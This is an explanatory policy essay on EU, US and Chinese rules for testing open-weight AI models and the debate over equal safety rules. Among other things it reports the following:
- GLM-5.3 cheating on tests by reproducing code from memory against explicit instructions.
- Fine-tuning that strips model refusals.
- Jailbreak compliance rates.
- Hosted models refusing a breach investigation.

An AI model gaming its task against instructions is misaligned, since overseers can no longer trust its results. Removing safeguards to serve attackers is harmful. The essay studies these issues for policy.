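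The EU's AI Act applies to companies that supply general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever they are based. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the Act, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning. They rely heavily on training compute, the number of basic calculations (floating point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can produce language or can produce images or video from a text description.

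Most duties fall on the "provider", usually the company that developed the model. Uploading weights to a public repository for the first time counts as placing the model on the market, and the developer is the provider even if another company runs the repository. For example, Z.ai is responsible for a model it uploads to Hugging Face. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its release, the company that builds the model into a European product becomes the provider instead, so a small business could be responsible for a model it didn't train.

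A provider normally has to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to businesses that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Article 53 of the EU AI Act waives the documentation and business information requirements if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use. Article 54 waives the representative on the same conditions. The copyright policy and training summary are still required because an open licence reveals little about the training data.

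The waived documentation includes the developer's record of how it tested the model and what it found. The Commission reasons that an open release is already highly transparent. That is true of the weights, but they do not contain the developer's test results, so an authority that wanted those results would have to rerun the tests.

### Which licences qualify

A licence qualifies for the EU's open-source exemption only if it lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. According to the European Commission, a developer loses the exemption if it limits the model to research, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate agreement from companies above a set number of users. Meta's Llama licences set that number at 700 million monthly users, so Llama models probably don't qualify.

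In other respects the EU is less demanding than the Open Source Initiative. It doesn't require developers to release the training code, or enough information about the data for someone to rebuild the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is only an open-weight model by the Initiative's definition, can therefore count as open source under the Act. A developer can also keep the EU exemption while forbidding specific uses, such as cyberattacks, that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the ban is proportionate. However, Xu and colleagues found that such restrictions often disappear from modified copies.

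The developer also can't make money from access to the model. It may sell optional support or a premium version alongside the free weights, but it loses the exemption if the model won't work without a paid service or is available only through a website that charges or shows advertisements. Collecting personal data also counts as payment, unless the developer uses the data only for the model's security. The developer of a gated model on Hugging Face may therefore check, for safety reasons, who is downloading it, but would probably lose the exemption by collecting contact details for marketing.

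### Where the exemption ends

The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, a category the Act bases on the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, and it may learn this before training starts. The developer can then argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards eliminate the risk. This is sensible for open models, since users can remove the safeguards.

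An open developer may have a better argument if its model lags behind the most capable ones. The guidelines compare a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so the standard rises as those models improve. A model six months behind the best closed models might escape the extra duties even if its hacking ability would have alarmed regulators a year earlier. The Commission would also consider how far the model exceeds the compute threshold, so the developer wouldn't necessarily win.

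The threshold can also miss capable models altogether. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which gives a rough estimate of its training compute:

compute ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × top speed × share of top speed achieved

2.1 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The top speed is approximately right for an H100 at 16-bit precision, and the 40% share is assumed but realistic. The legal count also includes some other computing, such as generating private training data, but that would have to exceed twice the main training run for the total to reach 10²⁵. So gpt-oss-120b was probably below the threshold, and EU law probably didn't require OpenAI's worst-case evaluation of it.

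### What the Code of Practice asks

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into specific steps. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which refused in July 2025, must show the Commission's AI Office that they comply in some other way.

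A company that signs must complete a full risk assessment before it places the model on the market. It has to define measurable levels of risk in advance, add a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. This is stricter than the holistic judgement that Tse and colleagues recommend. The company must also explain its decision in a report to the AI Office. The office would therefore see the kind of threshold that OpenAI kept from METR, but the public may see only a summary.

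The Code comes close to requiring worst-case evaluation. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers the company is worried about, and they must check whether safeguards withstand fine-tuning when the decision depends on those safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, whereas OpenAI required METR's proposals for gpt-oss to be feasible within 14. It also lists withholding the weights at first as a possible safeguard.

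A company can skip the independent evaluators that the Code normally requires if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, which means, among other things, that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. The Code lets the company disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk. A model that qualifies this way can apparently serve as the reference for the next one, once the company has completed its own assessment and submitted its report. After several small increases, a company's newest model could therefore be much more capable than the last one outsiders tested, although the company would still have to assess each model itself.

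### Duties that assume control

Some of the Code's duties are much harder to carry out once the weights are public.

| Duty | Developer that hosts its model | Developer that has published the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the model after release | Can analyse requests and answers | Can gather user feedback and watch forums and code repositories |
| Report serious incidents | Can search its own records for the cause | Often depends on victims, police or journalists to identify the model |
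| Restrict or withdraw the model if the risk becomes unacceptable | Can limit or close the service | Can delete its own download page |
| Protect the weights from theft | Must continue | Duty ends on publication |

The reporting deadlines are hard to apply to open models. A company has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved, but the developer of an open model may never find out. Under the Code, companies should check police and media reports, but these seldom identify the model.

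Developers must keep monitoring a model until they retire it "from being made available on the market". A developer that deletes its download page could argue that its duty has ended, even if thousands of copies are still in use. A better rule would take account of how widely people still use the model.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request that a provider recall a model, and to fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall has little effect on an open model, but the threat of a fine may make a developer more careful before publishing, when care is most useful.

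Companies must give outside evaluators free access to a model after release, and a public download satisfies this duty for the published version. An open release can also reduce other companies' duties, because the Code doesn't require a company to protect a model from theft if anyone can download a more capable one. Guarding the weaker model would achieve little, but the rule means that each stronger open release may exempt more closed models from this requirement.

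### When a modifier becomes the provider

Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the European Commission treats a change as significant if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

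The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this high threshold spares the vast majority of developers who adapt existing models. Those who cross it must document only their own changes and new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Act presumes the new one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties.

Three invented models show how the rules work together. Their compute follows a standard approximation:

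training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For example, a start-up might train a small model with 8 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens and publish it under the Apache 2.0 licence. Training would take about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to make it a general-purpose model but far below the threshold for systemic risk. The start-up would need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. It wouldn't have to document any tests, and this part of the Act wouldn't require it to run any.

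A larger company that trains an open model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens uses about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. It must notify the Commission and meet every duty in full, whatever the licence. If it follows the Code, it must assess the model before publishing the weights, and usually has to involve outside evaluators.

Someone downloads the larger model and fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The model stays the same size, so the compute depends only on the number of tokens, and the fine-tuning uses about one part in 1.5 million of the original training compute. The person would have to train it on more than 5 trillion tokens to pass the threshold of one-third of the original compute. They can upload the modified model without testing it or notifying anyone.

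The third case exposes a weakness in the rule, because a small amount of training can make a model much more dangerous. Che and colleagues needed no more than 16 training steps to undo most of the safeguards they tested. The one-third mark is only a guide, so the Commission could argue that removing refusals significantly changes a model's systemic risk, but it would first have to find whoever removed them.

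The guidelines justify the one-third mark by saying that a developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This implies, though the guidelines don't say so directly, that the original developer should try to foresee the effects of smaller modifications. For gpt-oss-120b, a third of the training compute is about 700,000 hours on an H100 chip, which would cost $1.4 million at an illustrative rent of $2 an hour. An adversary with the $1 million that OpenAI assumed would fall below that mark, within the range that the original developer ought to consider.

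### The United States from 2024 to 2025

US policy has changed from watching the risks of open models to promoting their release. In October 2023 President Biden asked NTIA, the telecommunications agency, to study models with widely available weights. In its July 2024 report, NTIA concluded that the evidence didn't justify restricting such models at the time, but it didn't rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence on marginal risk, compare it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to act.

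In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Before releasing a model, developers would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. They would also have needed outside auditors from 2026.

The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Supporters of open models objected that nobody could do this to copies on other people's computers. Legislators then limited the duty to copies and derivatives that the developer controlled, which made compliance possible but left the duty with no protective effect once the weights were public. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it singled out large and expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

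In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-source and open-weight models and left developers to decide whether to publish their models. It also directed CAISI to lead evaluations of AI models for national security.

### The federal testing programme of 2026

CAISI has no legal power to make companies submit their models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, those three companies agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI access to their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements dating from 2024. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, some on unreleased models. It also lacked a permanent basis in law, so a later administration could close it or change its purpose fairly easily.

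In June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. By 3 August the administration had finalised tests of hacking ability, according to an official quoted in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The official didn't immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results.

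The next day, White House officials discussed the rules with staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* cites two people familiar with the discussions, who said the officials told developers that the government wouldn't put open-weight models through the tests. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* also relies on unnamed people, and adds that the framework might remain private. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also report the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

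The evidence that the exclusion exists is therefore fairly good, but its scope is unclear. The phrase "lower-cost" in the last headline may describe open models in general, or it may limit the exclusion to cheaper ones. The government hadn't published a definition of "open-weight", so outsiders couldn't tell whether the exclusion covered a model that a company hosts first and publishes later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

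The exclusion may matter more for US developers than for Chinese ones, though much of the coverage focused on China. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot had little reason to volunteer their unreleased models for an American review. Meta attended the White House meeting, and Tech Policy Press lists Meta and the start-up Reflection AI among the American companies whose open models the exclusion seems to cover.

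CAISI can still test open-weight models without the programme, because it can download them like anyone else. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. With a common jailbreak, the most secure of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models CAISI tested. CAISI can use results like these, and the later ones for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, to warn defenders and buyers, but it had no power to delay any of the releases.

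### State laws

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

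SB 53 has no exemption for open models. Making a model available for others to modify or copy counts as deploying it, so a large developer must publish its summary by the time it publishes the weights. But the developer chooses its own tests and thresholds, and the law doesn't require outside evaluators or adversarial fine-tuning. A company could comply while testing only the published version of its model, if it hadn't committed to more in its framework.

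The law also contains its own version of marginal risk. It doesn't count the risk from information that is already public in a substantially similar form, unless the source is another AI model of the same general kind. A developer can therefore compare its model's answers with a textbook or a web search, but it can't excuse them by pointing to an open-weight model that someone else has published. This avoids some of the moving-baseline problem, but the rule covers only information, not what a model can do by itself, such as breaking into a network.

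New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach, but it gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Both deadlines pose the same difficulty for open developers as the EU's.

### China's safety framework

China's main guidance on AI safety comes from TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. It published the first edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and *Framework 2.0* on 15 September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first edition to a declaration of goals and principles. It also lists lightweight open-source models, which lowered the barriers to using AI, among the reasons for the new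 edition.

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the framework's second edition kept the first edition's structure but classified risks in more detail and introduced the principle of grading them, so that measures can depend on how serious a risk is. Grading could suit open models well if the grade reflected what people can do with modified weights. But the framework is guidance, so ignoring it doesn't break the law.

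China's binding rules apply mainly to services. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must do a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The measures don't cover research and development not offered to the public. They seem to require Z.ai to assess a public chatbot before launching it, but not to test how someone might modify the weights behind it. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 appears to have been its own choice.

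### Who must test before the weights come out

The regimes differ most over which models require testing and who chooses the tests.

| Where | Who must test an open model before publication | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The developer, usually with outside evaluators if it follows the Code | Models with systemic risk |
| United States, federal | Nobody | None |
| California, and New York from January 2027 | The developer, by methods it chooses | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP from developers with revenue above $500 million |
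| China | Apparently nobody, unless the developer also offers a public service | Services that could influence public opinion |

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, three days after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. If the estimate of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is right, neither the EU's compute threshold nor California's would have required OpenAI to test it. The most thorough published pre-release test of an open-weight model was therefore probably not required by any law in the table, and a less careful developer could have published a similar model without one.

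Only the EU has an established way to extend its duties to a capable model below the compute threshold. The Commission can designate such a model, and the developer's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. The Commission would probably need evidence of the model's abilities first, and for an open model much of that evidence appears only after people have downloaded the weights. To require a test before publication, the Commission would have to learn about the model while the developer was still training it, or change the threshold to depend on measured abilities as well as compute. The Act already allows the Commission to add benchmarks for this purpose.

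## The dispute over whether open models should meet the same safety rules

The White House left open-weight models out of its testing programme in August 2026, less than two weeks after technology companies began a public campaign against restricting them. Kimi K3 had just nearly matched the best US models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of training their models on answers from American ones.

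### Who wants what

The companies made their case in an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories on the first day (Fortune, 2026) and 235 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face signed it, as did Google and OpenAI, whose AI businesses depend on closed models.

The letter's signatories argue for wider access and competition, but they concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still think prohibition is the wrong response, because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They want testing and "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". Tying protections to demonstrated harms is in tension with testing before release, which looks for harms that haven't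 happened yet. The signatories take no position on whether such tests should be compulsory.

Anthropic was the only leading AI company that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

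Amodei instead proposes keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agrees with the signatories about access and competition, but disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

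Mark MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, also opposes a ban but supports testing open and closed models equally. In Tech Policy Press, he points to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached an outside company's systems during a hacking test because of a contractor's mistake. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing 1.2 less rigorously than 1.1 just because more people will be able to run it.

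The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers it misguided to treat open models as inherently more dangerous than closed ones. It sees a greater risk that government will favour one kind of model over the other and harm innovation and liberty. It also cites a January 2026 study in which open models reached more than 90% of closed models' performance. That result supports keeping open models available, but it also weakens the case for testing them less, since models that capable can probably do nearly as much damage as closed ones.

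The blogger Scott Alexander calls himself neutral in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He doubts that open weights will last, but he would rather wait for a first small disaster than put political effort into a ban now.

### Would equal rules amount to a ban?

Opponents of equal rules argue that safety rules require a developer to monitor its users and withdraw a dangerous model. The developer of an open model can't do either, so they say the rules would in effect forbid open models.

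The claim about what developers can't do is correct, and the July signatories concede most of it. Whether the claim about what rules require is correct depends on the rule. The original shutdown duty in California's SB 1047 required control over every copy. A developer can fully comply with a duty to test before release, because it still holds the only copy. Testing at that point also matters more for an open model, because its developer can't correct a mistake after release.

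This answers the usual argument but not a stronger version of it. Tse and colleagues argued that an ability that is acceptable in a hosted model may be too dangerous in a downloadable one, because the controls on a hosted service reduce some of the risk. The same limit on danger could therefore let one company host a model but stop another from publishing an equally capable one. Above a certain level of ability, equal rules would rule out open weights.

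In Anthropic's statement, Amodei praises open models that lack dangerous capabilities, but Alexander says the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If so, Alexander infers, a company could oppose a ban on open models in principle while supporting tests that every leading open model would soon fail.

Supporters of equal rules should admit this and defend it. The rule would hold both companies to the same limit on harm to the public, and the results would differ because the risks differ. Those results could also change, since better defences could make a given ability less dangerous and developers might find safeguards that survive modification. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as one promising approach, and says that testing should determine whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can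 reduce it.

Testing could also effectively ban small developers that can't afford it. In June 2026, Anthropic published a framework that would spare them. It would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill based on this framework. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model could foreseeably, and soon, either cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

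That is far from a ban on open models. But the size threshold doesn't fit Amodei's principle that all sufficiently capable models should face tests. A company with modest revenue could retrain someone else's open model to be far better at hacking and publish it without being covered.

### Enforcing a rule against a foreign developer

Several of the most capable open models come from China, where US law can't bind developers. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the weights. MacCarthy replies that most people get models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's servers, all of which US law can reach. A model that failed its tests would become harder to find and less attractive to ordinary users.

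This works better against casual misuse than against a criminal group that needs to get the file only once. Amodei's objection to banning Chinese models also applies. If Z.ai published a model that had failed an American test, forbidding US companies to use it would do little to stop attackers.

MacCarthy's other proposal is to make passing the tests a condition of access to the US market. This is more promising because it could influence developers before they publish a model. Chinese developers could lose users there, although free downloads earn them nothing directly. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that Chinese open-weight models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. MacCarthy and Amodei both conclude that the tests would eventually need China's cooperation, which they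 think is possible where the two countries share a danger, such as biological weapons.

Congress was moving towards compulsory tests by the end of 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three proposals that would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. A separate bill, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model before release, which could be extended by another 30 days. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

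A thirty-day deadline for government review looks feasible, since CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model came out. But allowing a release when the government misses the deadline makes much more sense for a hosted service than for an open model, because the developer can still restrict a hosted service once the results arrive.

### How open models help defenders

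Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 breach is the defenders' best example. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous agent system that got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and staff used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and find out what the intruder had done.

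Hugging Face first tried leading models from commercial providers. The analysis required submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Citing the company's later account, Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It says AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that running the model in-house kept the attacker's data and the exposed credentials from leaving its systems.

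The company advises other defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need it. It also says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The Open Secure AI Alliance argues in Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* that defenders everywhere need open tools they can inspect, adapt and control. Its founding members include Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face. The members plan to build and share such tools and use them to fix and disclose security flaws. One working group is helping the Linux Foundation draft a scheme for confidentially collecting reports of AI incidents and near misses so that others can learn from them, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

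The Alliance acknowledges that people can misuse open models and remove their safeguards. It calls for "rigorous evaluation" and clear rules against malicious misuse but doesn't specify who should evaluate a model or what result should stop a release. It asks governments to treat open models as defensive assets and opposes blanket restrictions.

The breach supports part of this position by showing that a defender may need a model that will handle attack material, and may have good reason to keep the work in-house. Closed developers could provide such a model by approving incident responders in advance, much as Anthropic gave Mozilla early access to Mythos Preview, but a hosted service can't easily let defenders keep the work in-house.

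Hugging Face could have used a tested open model just as well, so the breach doesn't show that developers should skip testing. Testing does take time, though. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June. A 30-day review starting that day would have ended on 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced the breach, so the investigators would have had to use an older open model. But many more attackers might also have had to wait.

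Defenders also need to know whether a model will follow their instructions. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks to carry out. The model refused none and completed three, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In separate tests, it repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach the right answer, though Irregular had explicitly forbidden this. A company that lets such a model work unsupervised on its network risks having it ignore instructions there too.

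### How the same models help attackers

GLM-5.2 also appealed to criminals because it would process attack material. In June, before the breach, a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around the model's safeguards.

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could help attackers by turning published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had the update. The experiment also helped defenders, because Mozilla closed a previously unpublished flaw after Epoch notified it, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report on the study. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome, even though Epoch spent roughly $100,000 trying. That may reflect better protection in Chrome, but a more capable model might still succeed. Epoch advises software makers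 to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

Closed models could already build working attacks from software security fixes. Anthropic found that its restricted Mythos Preview could do this with recent Firefox and Windows fixes, and that its public models could also build some attacks with their safeguards off. The release of GLM-5.3 matters because it gave people this ability without a provider who could monitor them or cut off their access.

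### What would decide which effect is larger

For attacks on published fixes, the outcome depends largely on a race between attackers and updates. Let D be the number of days between the publication of a fix and a user's installing it, and A the number of days an attacker needs to turn the fix into an attack. The user is exposed for:

exposure = D − A, or zero if A is larger than D

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user installs a fix after 14 days and an attacker needs 30 days to exploit the flaw. The user is never exposed. If an AI model cuts the attacker's time to 2 days, the user is exposed for 12 days. The software maker could prevent this by delivering updates within 2 days, if the user installed them at once.

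An open model can help any attacker with enough hardware exploit a software flaw sooner, while protection depends on thousands of separate organisations installing the fix. A browser maker can deliver fixes quickly through automatic updates, but a hospital may take longer because it has to check each update against its medical equipment. Using AI to find more flaws can temporarily increase the risk to organisations that update slowly, because each published fix gives attackers another clue.

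Defenders also gain in ways this calculation leaves out, since a flaw found and fixed early can't hurt users who have updated. To compare the two effects, researchers would need to know how many serious flaws defenders fix with open models that they couldn't have fixed with closed ones, and how many successful attacks depend on open models. The Hugging Face investigation and Epoch's experiment each show that one of the effects exists, but neither shows how often it occurs.

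The answer may also differ by field. Amodei worries that capable models could help people weaponise pandemic viruses quickly with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. A software company can distribute a fix in days. Even solid evidence that open models help defenders against hacking would therefore be of little use for judging the risks in biology.

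### Whose business the rules would serve

Closed developers would benefit from rules that held back open competitors. Anthropic, for example, earns its money from models that customers can't download. It reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

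The other side has just as much to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that businesses need to run open models, and it has agreed to buy Hugging Face, which depends on developers publishing those models. Together AI and Fireworks, which also signed the July letter, make money by running open models for customers. MacCarthy thinks lobbying by Nvidia and a new association of small technology companies helped get open models excluded from the government's tests.

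Some companies' positions are hard to explain by a single interest. OpenAI, which sells closed models and publishes open ones, signed the letter within days of the Axios report. It had warned against distillation, which the letter defends as a common and legitimate technique. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the company asked for compulsory safety rules that included evaluation before deployment. A company can oppose a ban and still support compulsory tests, but the letter alone gave little hint that OpenAI supported them. Fortune (2026) questioned whether the big companies' support for Chinese open models was genuine.

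A commercial motive is a reason to give a company's word less weight, but it isn't evidence that the company is wrong. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new open model is dangerous. A competitor would warn about it 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 80% of the time if it weren't. These numbers are invented. After hearing the warning, the chance that the model is dangerous is:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 33%

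The competitor's warning barely changes the chance that the model is dangerous, because the competitor would probably have given it even if the model were safe. But the warning doesn't lower that chance below 30%, so it is a mistake to conclude that the model must be safe because a competitor called it dangerous. Likewise, Nvidia's assurances that open models make everyone safer are weak evidence for that claim, but they aren't evidence against it.

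Test results can be credible even when the company reporting them has an interest in the outcome. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) summarises Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3. The model did almost as well as Mythos Preview on one test of building attacks, and Anthropic's researchers could weaken its refusals while leaving most of its normal abilities intact. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and try to repeat the work, whereas outsiders can't check Anthropic's claims about Claude as freely. Epoch and Irregular also found strong hacking abilities in GLM-5.3 with their own tests.

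A company's motives matter more when deciding who should write the rules and run the tests. Even a company that supports testing in good faith could propose thresholds that suit its own models, so neither Anthropic nor Nvidia should set them.

### Compromises on offer

Alexander's proposal amounts to a truce in which people who worry about open weights would state their predictions honestly but not campaign for a ban, and governments would act if a first, limited disaster proved those people right. He expects AI to make attacks slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more effective, so the first AI-assisted attack should be small enough to serve as a warning.

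If governments restricted open models only after an attack, supporters of these models would keep their freedom for now but would probably face a harsh reaction afterward. People worried about the risks would have to accept some early victims and the fact that a ban couldn't recall the weights used in the first attack, though it might prevent the release of a more dangerous model.

Alexander recognises that biological attacks may be too rare for this to work. If attempts happen at random, at an average rate of r a year, and the period between slightly and vastly more effective attacks lasts T years, then:

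chance of at least one warning = 1 − e^(−r × T)

Over a period of six months, the chance is about 63% with two attempts a year and about 22% with one attempt every two years. These numbers are again invented, but they show that waiting is much more likely to work for hacking, where attacks happen every day. Alexander thinks AI would make biological attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone would be enough to alarm governments.

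The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes tying antitrust protection to the release of open-weight models. Leading American developers want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Under the plan, a developer that claimed the protection would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

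Closed developers could no longer keep all their models private, and competitors could study and build on the ones they released. Supporters of open models would get a steady supply of American model weights but would have to accept that an outside evaluator could stop a release. The government would tolerate more cooperation among companies that are supposed to compete.

The trade wouldn't bind Z.ai or Moonshot, or an American company that didn't want the antitrust protection. It could still draw users away from Chinese models, which the Manhattan Institute considers a security risk in themselves. But the institute admits that few American models may be at once strong enough to beat the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to their developers' intellectual property.

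If the best Chinese open model were too dangerous to pass the evaluation, an American model that passed might be too weak to replace it, at least for hacking. The evaluators would then have to choose between failing an American model that matched it and relaxing the test because the Chinese model was already available.
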